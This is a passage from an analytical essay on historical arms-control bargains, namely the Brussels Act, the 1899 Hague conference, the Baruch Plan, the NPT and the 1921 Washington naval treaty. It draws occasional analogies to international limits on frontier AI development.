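The colonial powers had attempted something similar in Africa half a century earlier. Seventeen states signed the Brussels Act on 2 July 1890 and presented it as a measure against the slave trade. Article VIII prohibited the import of firearms, especially rifles, into a zone between the 20th parallel north and the 22nd parallel south, which covers most of Africa south of the Sahara. The zone stretched from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean and included islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. The powers argued that guns played a leading part in slave raids and in wars between African peoples. But the ban applied only as far as the state of their frontiers allowed, which gave them grounds for not enforcing it.

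Article IX set out how the ban would work. Under the official English text in The London Gazette, importers had to deposit every gun, at their own cost, in a public warehouse under government control. Officials were not to release rifles, magazine guns or breech-loaders, whole or in parts. Traders could sell only common gunpowder and flintlocks with unrifled barrels, and only in regions that the local authorities chose. The authorities could never choose a region where the slave trade went on. Every six months, traders had to report where the guns and powder had gone and how much remained in store.

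Flintlocks were far inferior to rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and keep it on course. Hoya reproduces the results of a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. The muskets had smooth barrels, like flintlocks, but a more modern firing mechanism. The rifles were muzzle-loaders of the Minié type.

| Distance in yards | Hits with muskets | Hits with Minié rifles |
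|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 42.5% | 80% |
| 300 | 16% | 55% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 52.5% |

By 1890 the Minié was out of date. European armies had magazine rifles, which fired much faster, so Africans with legal guns would have been at an even greater disadvantage than the table suggests.

The Act placed no limit on the weapons of the colonial governments' own forces. Travellers could bring a gun if their government declared that it was for personal defence, and other people could have one if they gave sufficient guarantees that they would not pass it on. Officials marked these guns and issued licences for five years at a time. The articles on firearms do not explicitly bar Africans from owning rifles, but they let colonial officials decide whose guarantees are sufficient.

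Hardly anyone from the zone had a say in these rules. The signatories included the main colonial powers, the United States, Russia, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. The Congo also signed, but its sovereign was King Leopold II of Belgium. The Sultan of Zanzibar was the only signatory who lived in the zone. *General Act—Slave Trade*, in U.S. Statutes at Large, lists Sir John Kirk and William Göhring as his delegates. Kirk was also a delegate for Britain, and Göhring for Germany.

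Slave raiders did rely on guns, so the powers' stated reason was more than a pretext. But the powers were also dividing Africa among themselves, and Africans used guns to resist conquest. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, wanted to limit the trade in modern rifles partly to stop the Arabs of East Africa from arming against Europeans. Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, concludes that the ban served the empires' shared interests and grew out of their cooperation in a naval blockade of the East African coast. *Zoning Control* (2022) goes further, arguing that the Act's zones gave colonial rule a legal justification in humanitarian language.

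Of the cases in this section, this one is closest to the complaint about a man who keeps his gun and wants his neighbours to hand over theirs. It is worse in one respect, because the powers did not ask Africans to agree. Leaving them out also made agreement easy. Each signatory gave up some sales to Africa but none of its own weapons, and the troops it sent inland faced fewer rifles. Africans gave up the most, but they had no part in the agreement and no reason to comply with it.

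### How well the ban worked

The Act came into force on 31 August 1891, according to UK Parliament's *General Act of the Brussels Conference relative to the African Slave Trade*. Old Africa's *Arms Trade in East Africa* describes how traders soon evaded it by moving their business to Muscat in Arabia, Djibouti and the Somali coast, where sailing boats called dhows carried the guns. The British navy sent patrols after them. Muscat lay outside the zone, but Djibouti was a French port inside it, and France had signed the Act. In 1896 an Ethiopian army with tens of thousands of modern rifles destroyed an Italian force at Adwa, well within the zone.

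Several powers thought they had to go further. A protocol (FCDO, 1908) explicitly banned the sale of all firearms to "natives" in part of the zone for four years, including the flintlocks that the Act had still allowed.

Historians disagree about how much the Act achieved. Some regard it as promises that governments mostly ignored, while others find that officials applied it more widely than people once thought. Smugglers did get rifles through, but that is not evidence of how many the ban kept out. The Act lasted until the end of the First World War, and diplomats later proposed similar special zones in the League of Nations and the early United Nations. Persia, which had signed the Brussels Act, was among the states that objected to such controls in those later debates.

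The pattern of evasion is unsurprising, because buyers in the zone would pay well for a rifle, and every trader who obeyed the ban left more business to those who did not. A supplier's government lost little if some of the guns reached another empire's colony. An agreement among suppliers can therefore be hard to enforce even if it is easy to sign.

### The Russian proposal at The Hague

Russia's proposal was different because it would have bound Russia itself. On 24 August 1898 the Russian government invited other governments, in the name of Tsar Nicholas II, to a conference on halting the growth of armaments. *The First Hague Conference*, the journal Andrew D. White kept as an American delegate, records that the answers were favourable and that the Russian foreign minister sent a more detailed circular on 11 January 1899. The circular proposed that states stop increasing their armed forces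 and military budgets for a fixed period. It also proposed that they adopt no new kinds of firearms or explosives, and no gunpowder stronger than the kinds already in use.

Delegations from 26 countries met at The Hague in May 1899. According to 239 Days, a popular history site, many delegates soon suspected that Russia had proposed the talks because it could not keep up with Britain and Germany. The largest expense was modern field artillery. The new guns fired much faster than the old ones, and a great power with a large army needed thousands of them.

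The suspicion was well founded. Early in 1898 the Russian war minister, Alexei Kuropatkin, learned that Austria-Hungary was about to buy rapid-firing guns. He suggested that the two empires agree to do without them, which would have saved Russia a great deal of money. The Russian foreign ministry developed this idea into a proposal to all the powers. The tsar may have been sincere, but even a selfish motive did not make the offer bad for other governments, which would have saved money too.

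The Russian delegates first asked for a five-year freeze on the size of armies at home, with colonial troops exempt. The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, objected that the number of soldiers was a poor measure of an army's strength, which also depended on how long the men served, how well they were trained, and how quickly railways could carry them to the frontier. A state could keep to its number of soldiers and still become more dangerous by building more railways.

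The proposal on new kinds of firearms also met resistance. Britain relied on better weapons to make up for its small army, so a limit on technology would have harmed it more than it harmed a country with millions of conscripts. *The Peace Conference*, a telegram printed in New Zealand's *Grey River Argus* in June 1899, reported that the British delegates had kept their freedom of action on the Russian proposal to prohibit improved rifles. The American secretary of state, John Hay, had told his delegates that he doubted the wisdom of restraining American inventors.

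### What counts as a new rifle

Delegates also objected that nobody could distinguish an improved rifle from a new one. The British army's Enfield of the 1850s, which loaded through the muzzle, illustrates the difficulty. In the 1860s British arsenals converted it into the Snider by cutting open the rear of the barrel and fitting a hinged block. Soldiers could load the Snider from behind and fire it several times as fast, though the barrel and much of the rest were unchanged. A treaty that allowed improvements would have allowed this conversion, while a ban on all improvements would have stopped armies from correcting even small faults.

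The Russian delegates tried to solve the problem by proposing numerical limits on such things as a rifle's weight, calibre, muzzle velocity and rate of fire. Such limits are easier to apply than the word "new", but they also show designers which features they can still improve to gain an advantage. AI developers could exploit the same weakness in a cap on the size of training runs. The drafters of a rule against new frontier models would also have to decide whether further training of an existing model makes it a new one.

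Compliance was even harder to check, because governments designed and made many of their rifles in their own arsenals, and the Russian proposal gave foreign inspectors no right to enter them. A few engineers could develop a new rifle in secret. Rivals would probably notice once an army issued it to hundreds of thousands of men, but by then the cheating government would have had years to prepare. As in the repeated game, such a delay makes restraint harder to maintain.

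### What the conference adopted

The conference adopted neither the freeze on forces nor the ban on new firearms. Press' *The Peace Conference*, another newspaper telegram, reported on 30 June that a committee had found Russia's plan for limiting navies unacceptable. The conference expressed only nonbinding wishes. In its Final Act, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes, it asked governments to study rifles and naval guns with a view to agreeing on new types and calibres, and to examine whether they could limit their armed forces and war budgets.

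Delegates did agree to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and to bans on shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas and on bullets that expand in the body. Armies gave up little by accepting the balloon ban, because they could not yet aim explosives from a balloon with any accuracy. Britain had expanding bullets and wanted to keep them, so it voted against banning them. These bans also avoided the difficulty over new rifles, since an officer can tell whether a bullet expands without comparing it with an earlier model.

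Russia bought the artillery it had hoped to avoid buying, and adopted its first rapid-firing field gun in 1900. The other powers also kept rearming. A second conference at The Hague in 1907 set no limit on armaments, and the same powers were at war in 1914.

### Who gains from a freeze

A freeze fixes the balance between rivals on the day it starts. Whether a side wants one depends on how it expects the balance to change otherwise, so a freeze can appeal even to a side that is behind. Russia was behind in artillery and proposed a freeze because it expected to fall further behind without one.

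Suppose army A has 100 batteries of modern guns and army B has 40, so B is 40% as strong as A. A plans to add 30 batteries a year for five years. The table shows how strong B would be relative to A after those five years without a freeze.

| Batteries B adds each year | A after five years | B after five years | B's strength relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 12 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
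| 50 | 250 | 290 | 116% |

A freeze keeps the figure at 40%. If B can afford only 2 batteries a year, the freeze protects B and A gives up a growing lead, but if B can add 50, the freeze protects A. If B can add 12, the balance would end up where it began even without a freeze, so a freeze would save both sides the price of the guns and leave neither worse off. A proposal like the tsar's makes the most sense in this last case, where an arms race is pure waste.

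Neither side knows the other's future, so each has to guess. Both will refuse a freeze if A expects to pull ahead and B expects to catch up, but both may sign if each fears losing ground. An offer to freeze is also evidence of what the proposer expects, so rivals are suspicious of it. Delegates were suspicious of Russia for this reason in 1899, as Chinese commentators have been of the American companies that call for a slowdown.

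The terms of a freeze can make it more attractive to one side. A ban on only the types of gun that no army has yet adopted works like a fixed ceiling on AI, because a country with old guns can still catch up. In 1899, such a ban would have suited the weaker armies better than a rule limiting each army to the types it already had. But it would have saved Russia less money, because Russia would still have been free, and under pressure, to buy rapid-firing guns.

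The starting date matters for the same reason. A state halfway through rearming wants a later date, while a state that has just finished wants an earlier one. If governments announce the date well in advance, each has a reason to order as many guns as it can before then, so the negotiations may speed up the arms race they are meant to stop.

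## Nuclear weapons: asking others to abstain while keeping one's own

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that no country should have them. It had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and owned about ten more bombs by the summer of 1946. The Soviet Union had none but was working hard to build one. Both governments said they wanted to abolish the weapon, and they spent the second half of 1946 arguing about who should give up what first.

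### The American plan

Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American offer on 14 June 1946. An international Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after governments had agreed on a system of control, put it into operation and fixed punishments for cheating.

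Baruch took most of this from a report that a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department in March. The group thought that inspectors alone could not stop a government from hiding a bomb programme inside a civilian one, so it wanted the Authority to run the dangerous plants itself. Baruch explained that if only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, any other plant of that kind would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The group also wanted to spread the Authority's plants over many countries, so that no state would be far behind if the system collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

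Spreading the plants among countries shortened the time a country would need to build a bomb if it broke the agreement. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, while one that seized a plant on its own soil could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be swift and certain. The five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any action against themselves, and he insisted that they give up that veto in atomic matters.

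Critics thought Baruch's demand to abolish the veto was useless. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could still act against it, and even go to war, despite a veto. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to give way.

### The Soviet plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that started with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's plan. States would ban the bomb at once and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the speech, adds that each state would have six months to pass its own laws against violations.

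| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium, thorium and dangerous plants | All states ban the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States keeps them until control works | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Checks | The Authority's staff have free access | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
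| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

According to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said at the end of July that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace. He added that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or go without an agreement. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) gave the usual Western answer, that a ban without simultaneous inspection offered little security.

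The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn. One of Gromyko's scientific advisers had warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any inspection. In November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. The cables between them appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow kept its veto.

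### Why the order mattered so much

On paper, the two plans had much the same outcome, with no national bombs and some international control. They differed most in what each side would have if the agreement collapsed halfway.

| If the agreement collapsed after the first steps of | The United States would have | The Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|
| The American plan | Its bombs, its factories and a survey of Soviet uranium | Fewer secrets and no bombs |
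| The Soviet plan | Its factories and knowledge, but no bombs | A secret bomb programme that nobody had inspected |

Wallace described the American plan as a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. The plan required Moscow to show both cards before Washington decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The Soviet plan gave Moscow a similar advantage, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had looked for a Soviet programme.

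Going first is a gamble on the other side's honesty. Suppose a state gains G if both sides complete the agreement and loses L if it makes its concession and the other then cheats. It should go first only if its confidence in the other side, p, satisfies

pG ≥ (1 − p)L, that is, p ≥ L/(L + G)

With G = 2 and L = 6, each side needs to be 75% confident that the other will cooperate. If they split their concessions into ten equal parts and exchange them one at a time, a side loses only 0.6 if its partner cheats at the first chance, so it needs to be only about 23% confident.

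The concessions of 1946 were harder to divide evenly. A government that has shown foreigners where its mines and laboratories are cannot take the information back, and they could use it to choose bombing targets. The last bombs are also worth more than the first, because a state that secretly kept one after everyone else had disarmed would have a monopoly.

American officials disagreed about the stages. In November 1945 the science adviser Vannevar Bush proposed a sequence that ended with American bombs being converted to peaceful uses. The State Department's December version let the parties begin a stage before finishing the previous one. When Secretary of State James Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow that month, he left out important passages about the stages, and an angry Truman made him put them back.

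### The tests at Bikini

The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll on 1 and 25 July 1946, while the Commission was discussing the American plan to abolish such weapons. The navy wanted to learn how well its ships would withstand an atomic attack. The National Park Service describes the operation as a demonstration of American power that used 242 ships, 156 aircraft and 42,000 men, and forced 162 islanders from their homes. Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, estimates that the two explosions used about a fifth of the American stock of bombs and yielded little military knowledge.

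The Americans had announced the tests in advance and invited Soviet observers. One observer, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, wrote a long report for Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. Beria summarised it for Stalin.

Two days before the second test, Wallace wrote to Truman about how American conduct looked from outside. His letter, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), listed the tests, the continued production of bombs, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases over half the globe. He thought these must make other countries believe the United States was "only paying lip service to peace at the conference table". He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. Truman asked him to resign that September, after Wallace also criticised his policy in public.

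The tests were consistent with the American offer, because Baruch had said openly that production would continue until control was working, but they made the offer harder to believe. A government that expected to give up its bombs soon would have had less reason to use up a fifth of them learning how to fight with them. The tests cannot explain the Soviet decision to build a bomb, because Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, almost a year earlier.

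### Why the talks failed

At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical value because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko was still asking for an early, separate ban on the bomb, while the approved report made the ban part of a single treaty on control. United Nations minutes show delegates having the same argument after more than three years of debate.

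Baruch bears some of the blame for the failure of the talks. He changed a plan that experts had drafted, partly because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for it. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks. American generals thought they needed the bomb to protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army, and by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration and the Soviet government were both negotiating mainly for propaganda. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seen so much of the Soviet Union that Stalin would have regarded them as a threat to the country's survival.

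Many American officials also thought failure was an acceptable risk, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By then the United States had more than 100, and ten years later the two countries together had more than 10,000.

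Looking back forty years later, Gromyko did not think Stalin would have agreed even if the Americans had disarmed first. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. According to the newspaper report *Wallace Again*, Wallace himself granted that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up. If they were right, the two sides argued about the order of steps, but changing the order would not have ended the dispute.

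### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of each side

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to disarm, but they both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that meet this definition also hold the vetoes in the UN Security Council. All other members promise under Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and agree under Article III to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs.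 The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections.

In return, the five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.

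Article VI is much weaker than Article II. It requires states to negotiate about disarmament, which they can do for decades without dismantling any warheads. It sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. It is also hard to tell who has broken it, because each side in a negotiation can blame the other. And since the same sentence mentions general disarmament, an armed state can argue that it need not give up its nuclear weapons until countries have given up their conventional weapons too.

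In 1996 the International Court of Justice tried to strengthen the article with a non-binding advisory opinion. The judges agreed unanimously that states must bring their negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, which includes Bikini, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only three of the cases went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without deciding whether any state had broken the law.

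Like Baruch's plan, the treaty puts control before disarmament, but it omits his commitment to dispose of the bombs once control works. Non-nuclear members must keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons from the day they join, while the five nuclear-weapon states can decide when to fulfill their promise to disarm.

More than 180 states without nuclear weapons have accepted these terms. They had a reason that does not depend on the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, because most countries fear a neighbour's bomb more than one in Washington or Moscow. A country that joins the NPT agrees not to have a bomb and gains some assurance that its neighbours won't have one either. The treaty is unequal between these countries and the five, but among neighbours it works as mutual restraint, backed by inspectors.

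### India's refusal

India wanted a nonproliferation treaty but objected to the NPT. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for a fair balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Indian diplomats argued that the NPT lacked this balance, because it barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but let the five nuclear states keep adding to their stocks. China was a more pressing worry. It had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty would have let it keep its weapons while India promised to have none.

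India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh defended the weapons tests that year in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

Principle and self-interest both explain this refusal, so the refusal alone does not show which came first. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, proposed that the nuclear-armed states get rid of all their weapons by 2010, and that countries able to build a bomb promise in the meantime not to do so. The armed states did not accept. The offer may have been sincere, but it carried little risk for India, which could be fairly sure that it would never have to keep its side. Pakistan's offer to join the NPT if India did carried little risk for the same reason.

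### The bargain since 1995

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave states without the bomb some power over those with it, since they could threaten to let the treaty lapse or renew it only for short periods. At a conference in New York in May 1995, the members agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear-armed states supported political commitments that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and talks on ending the production of bomb material.

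Countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. The United States has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) lists Russia's withdrawal among several recent failures of arms control. The talks on bomb material have produced no treaty. States without the bomb can complain at the review conferences held about every five years, but those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Their only stronger threat is to leave the NPT, which would also free their neighbours to seek the bomb.

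Many states without nuclear weapons turned instead to a treaty that bans possession for everyone. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. Its drafters avoided the old dispute about order by letting an armed state either disarm before joining or join first and then disarm on a fixed schedule. No armed state has done either, and most allies that rely on American nuclear weapons have also stayed out.

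The largest reductions came from bargains between the two biggest owners. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and American and Russian cuts account for nearly all of the decline. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

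### Does disarmament make others more willing to abstain?

Supporters of disarmament have long argued that the NPT would be stronger if the nuclear-armed states cut their arsenals. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined this argument in "Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation" (*International Security*, winter 2012–13). He identified the different ways disarmament might affect other countries and considered the reasoning and evidence for each. For example, cuts might make the treaty seem fairer, but they might also alarm allies who rely on the weapons for protection. He treated disarmament as one of several influences, which could help without being decisive.

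In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), Matthew Kroenig compared the size of the American arsenal over the years with other countries' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb, and found no statistical relationship.

The broad history fits his result. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, while most of the world joined the NPT. The stockpile then shrank steeply, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons as it fell. South Africa dismantled its six bombs in the same period, but mainly because the threats it had feared were receding.

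None of the five has ever given up its last bomb, so this evidence compares very large arsenals with large ones and doesn't show what would happen if the armed states approached zero. A country that fears American bombs has little reason to feel safer when the number falls from 20,000 to 5,000.

The armed states also ask other countries to do more than forgo the bomb. They want stricter inspections, tighter export controls and support for sanctions, and here resentment has visibly reduced cooperation. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret bomb programme alongside the facilities they were checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil has declined to sign it, and said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the armed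 states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also has technology it would like to keep private, so unfairness may be only part of its reason.

### What else kept states from the bomb

A rival explanation is that countries abstained mostly because of protection and pressure. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built bombs, but the United States promised to defend them. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that countries with such promises were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. If this explanation is right, American disarmament could do harm, because an ally that stops trusting its protector may want a bomb.

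The United States protected South Korea but also pressed it not to build nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s South Korea began a secret weapons programme when it feared that American troops would leave. Washington pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant that could have extracted plutonium, and warned Seoul that the alliance was in danger. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and dropped the purchase.

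Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions works mostly by deterring countries before any sanctions are imposed. Countries that depend on American trade and aid expect punishment and never start a nuclear weapons programme. Those that start anyway tend to depend less on the United States, so the sanctions imposed on them usually fail, and people underestimate how well the threat works.

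Protection and pressure do not explain every decision to abstain. Sweden studied a bomb for years and gave up the idea in the 1960s, though it had no formal ally to defend it. Its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would make the country safer, and many Swedes thought the weapon wrong. Protection is also not always reliable. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it twice.

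Inspections have a mixed record too. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme before 1991, but in 1992 they caught North Korea giving a false account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection did not prevent the test, because no one was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the programme by force.

### Who can ask for what he will not do

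The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is evidence that states can ask others to give up what they keep themselves, since more than 180 states agreed to such a request from five nuclear-armed ones. The request was unfair, and many of those who accepted it said so. They agreed because the treaty restrained their neighbours, because they had a nuclear-armed ally, or because the consequences of refusing would have been too serious. The five states' poor standing to make the request did not prevent the agreement, though it has probably made later requests harder.

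None of this would help much with a country of equal power. The Baruch Plan also asked another country, the Soviet Union, to abstain while the United States kept its weapons for a time. The Soviet Union was a great power with its own weapons programme and no need of American protection, and it refused to abstain, as India did later. Washington and Moscow agreed on lasting limits only after the Soviet Union had caught up, and those limits applied to both countries.

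China's position in AI is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946 than to South Korea's in 1975. It already has developers near the frontier, and the United States cannot offer it protection in return for stopping. The United States might persuade smaller countries to forgo frontier AI while continuing its own work, if it gave them access to the technology and some security in exchange. To persuade China, it would also have to limit American developers. Checking those limits may be harder than it was under New START, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

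## Two offers to disarm first: warships in 1921 and biological weapons in 1969

The United States kept its nuclear weapons while it proposed the Baruch Plan and the NPT, but on two other occasions its leaders began by saying what they would give up. On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes told a conference in Washington that the United States would scrap 30 of its largest warships if Britain and Japan scrapped warships too. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did.

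### How Hughes opened the Washington Conference

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns. Congress had approved 16 in 1916. Japan was building a rival fleet, and Britain planned four ships modelled on the *Hood*, the largest warship afloat.

According to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), Hughes mastered the technical details of his plan himself, kept American naval officers on his side without letting them take control, and told the other governments nothing about it until the conference opened. Admirals in London and Tokyo therefore had no time to prepare objections, and the public heard the offer as soon as the delegates did.

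Hughes's speech appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). He recalled that the two Hague conferences had failed to limit armaments. He argued that governments could not regulate a building race, because each new programme led to another, and that they had to end it at once. He said no navy should have to make the sacrifice alone. The United States had 15 ships under construction, some of them more than 80% complete, and had already spent over $330 million on them. Hughes offered to scrap them all, along with 15 older battleships, if Britain and Japan accepted the plan, and he named the ships that those two countries would have to give up. The plan also barred the start of any new capital ship for at least ten years.

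The Spectator (1921) reported that the proposal "positively startled everybody who heard it". The magazine thought that old-school diplomats would have discussed the political disputes first, then cut their fleets to match, and probably ended up with nothing. Hughes had separated the two subjects, so committees could discuss China and the Pacific islands while the conference dealt with the ships.

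### What each navy would give up

The table shows the proposal in thousands of tons.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships scrapped or cancelled | 618 | 172 | 289 |
| Older ships scrapped | 228 | 411 | 160 |
| Total given up | 846 | 583 | 449 |
| Ships kept | 501 | 604 | 300 |
| Limit for later replacements | 500 | 500 | 300 |

An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10.

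The United States gave up the most, especially in new ships. Britain's new ships were only plans, and it had already scrapped some of the old ones on the list. If all three countries had finished the new ships in the table and kept their old ones, Britain would have had 88% of American tonnage and Japan 56%. Hughes offered them 100% and 60%. (These figures leave out eight more Japanese ships that Japan had planned but not begun, and could hardly afford.)

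The American lead was less certain than the table suggests, because many members of Congress wanted to spend less on the navy and might have refused to pay to finish the ships. Like the tsar in 1899, Hughes made an offer that would save his own government money. But the United States had the largest economy and would probably have had the advantage in a building race, so the other powers could not easily dismiss his offer as a trick by the weaker side.

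Hughes based each country's share on the fleet it already had, counting the work done on unfinished ships. This spared the conference an argument about how large a navy each country needed. It also required Japan to accept a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain, which many Japanese officers never forgave.

### Why battleships were easy to count

A battleship was hard to build in secret, unlike the new rifles that Russia had tried to ban in 1899. Building one took thousands of workers about three years in one of the few shipyards large enough, and foreign naval attachés could watch the hull grow. Parliaments voted the money in public. Hughes could therefore measure a whole navy's strength by the tonnage of its capital ships, and he proposed no inspectors.

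He did propose that each government tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel, finished the ship and scrapped the old one, and how large the new ship would be. Other rules closed off ways of cheating. No country could make parts of hulls, engines or guns before it had authorised a ship, since a stock of parts would have let it build a fleet quickly after leaving the agreement. No country could buy warships abroad or sell its own to another navy.

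Hughes left naval aircraft out of his offer because commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for military use. Limits on naval aircraft would have had to cover civil aviation too, and limits on AI chips raise the same difficulty. In 1921 few admirals believed that aircraft could decide a war at sea, so the gap seemed small.

### The ratio and the Japanese telegrams

Hughes's figures gave the United States, Britain and Japan fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. They expected an American fleet to lose part of its strength while crossing the Pacific, and thought Japan would need at least 70% to defeat it near home.

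The American government knew how far Japan would retreat. Herbert Yardley's secret code-breaking office, later known as the Black Chamber, read the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November Tokyo told them to hold out for 70%, to fall back to 65% if they had to, and to accept 60% as a last resort if the United States agreed not to strengthen its Pacific bases. Hughes could therefore wait for the lowest figure.

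Japan might have agreed anyway. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, did not think Japan could win a shipbuilding race with the United States, and the navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. In return, the United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on Guam, in the Philippines or in Hong Kong, which made it much harder for them to attack Japan.

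Five countries signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It raised the limits slightly, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, and gave France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan had just completed the *Mutsu*, one of the ships on Hughes's list, and insisted on keeping it. In exchange, the Americans finished two more of theirs and the British built two new ones.

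Yardley published the story of the telegrams in 1931, after the government had closed his office. His book sold well in Japan, where it helped the officers who regarded the treaty as a humiliation. Knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept had helped Hughes get the ratio he wanted, and the disclosure of this made the ratio harder for Japanese moderates to defend.

### Cruisers and the end of the treaty

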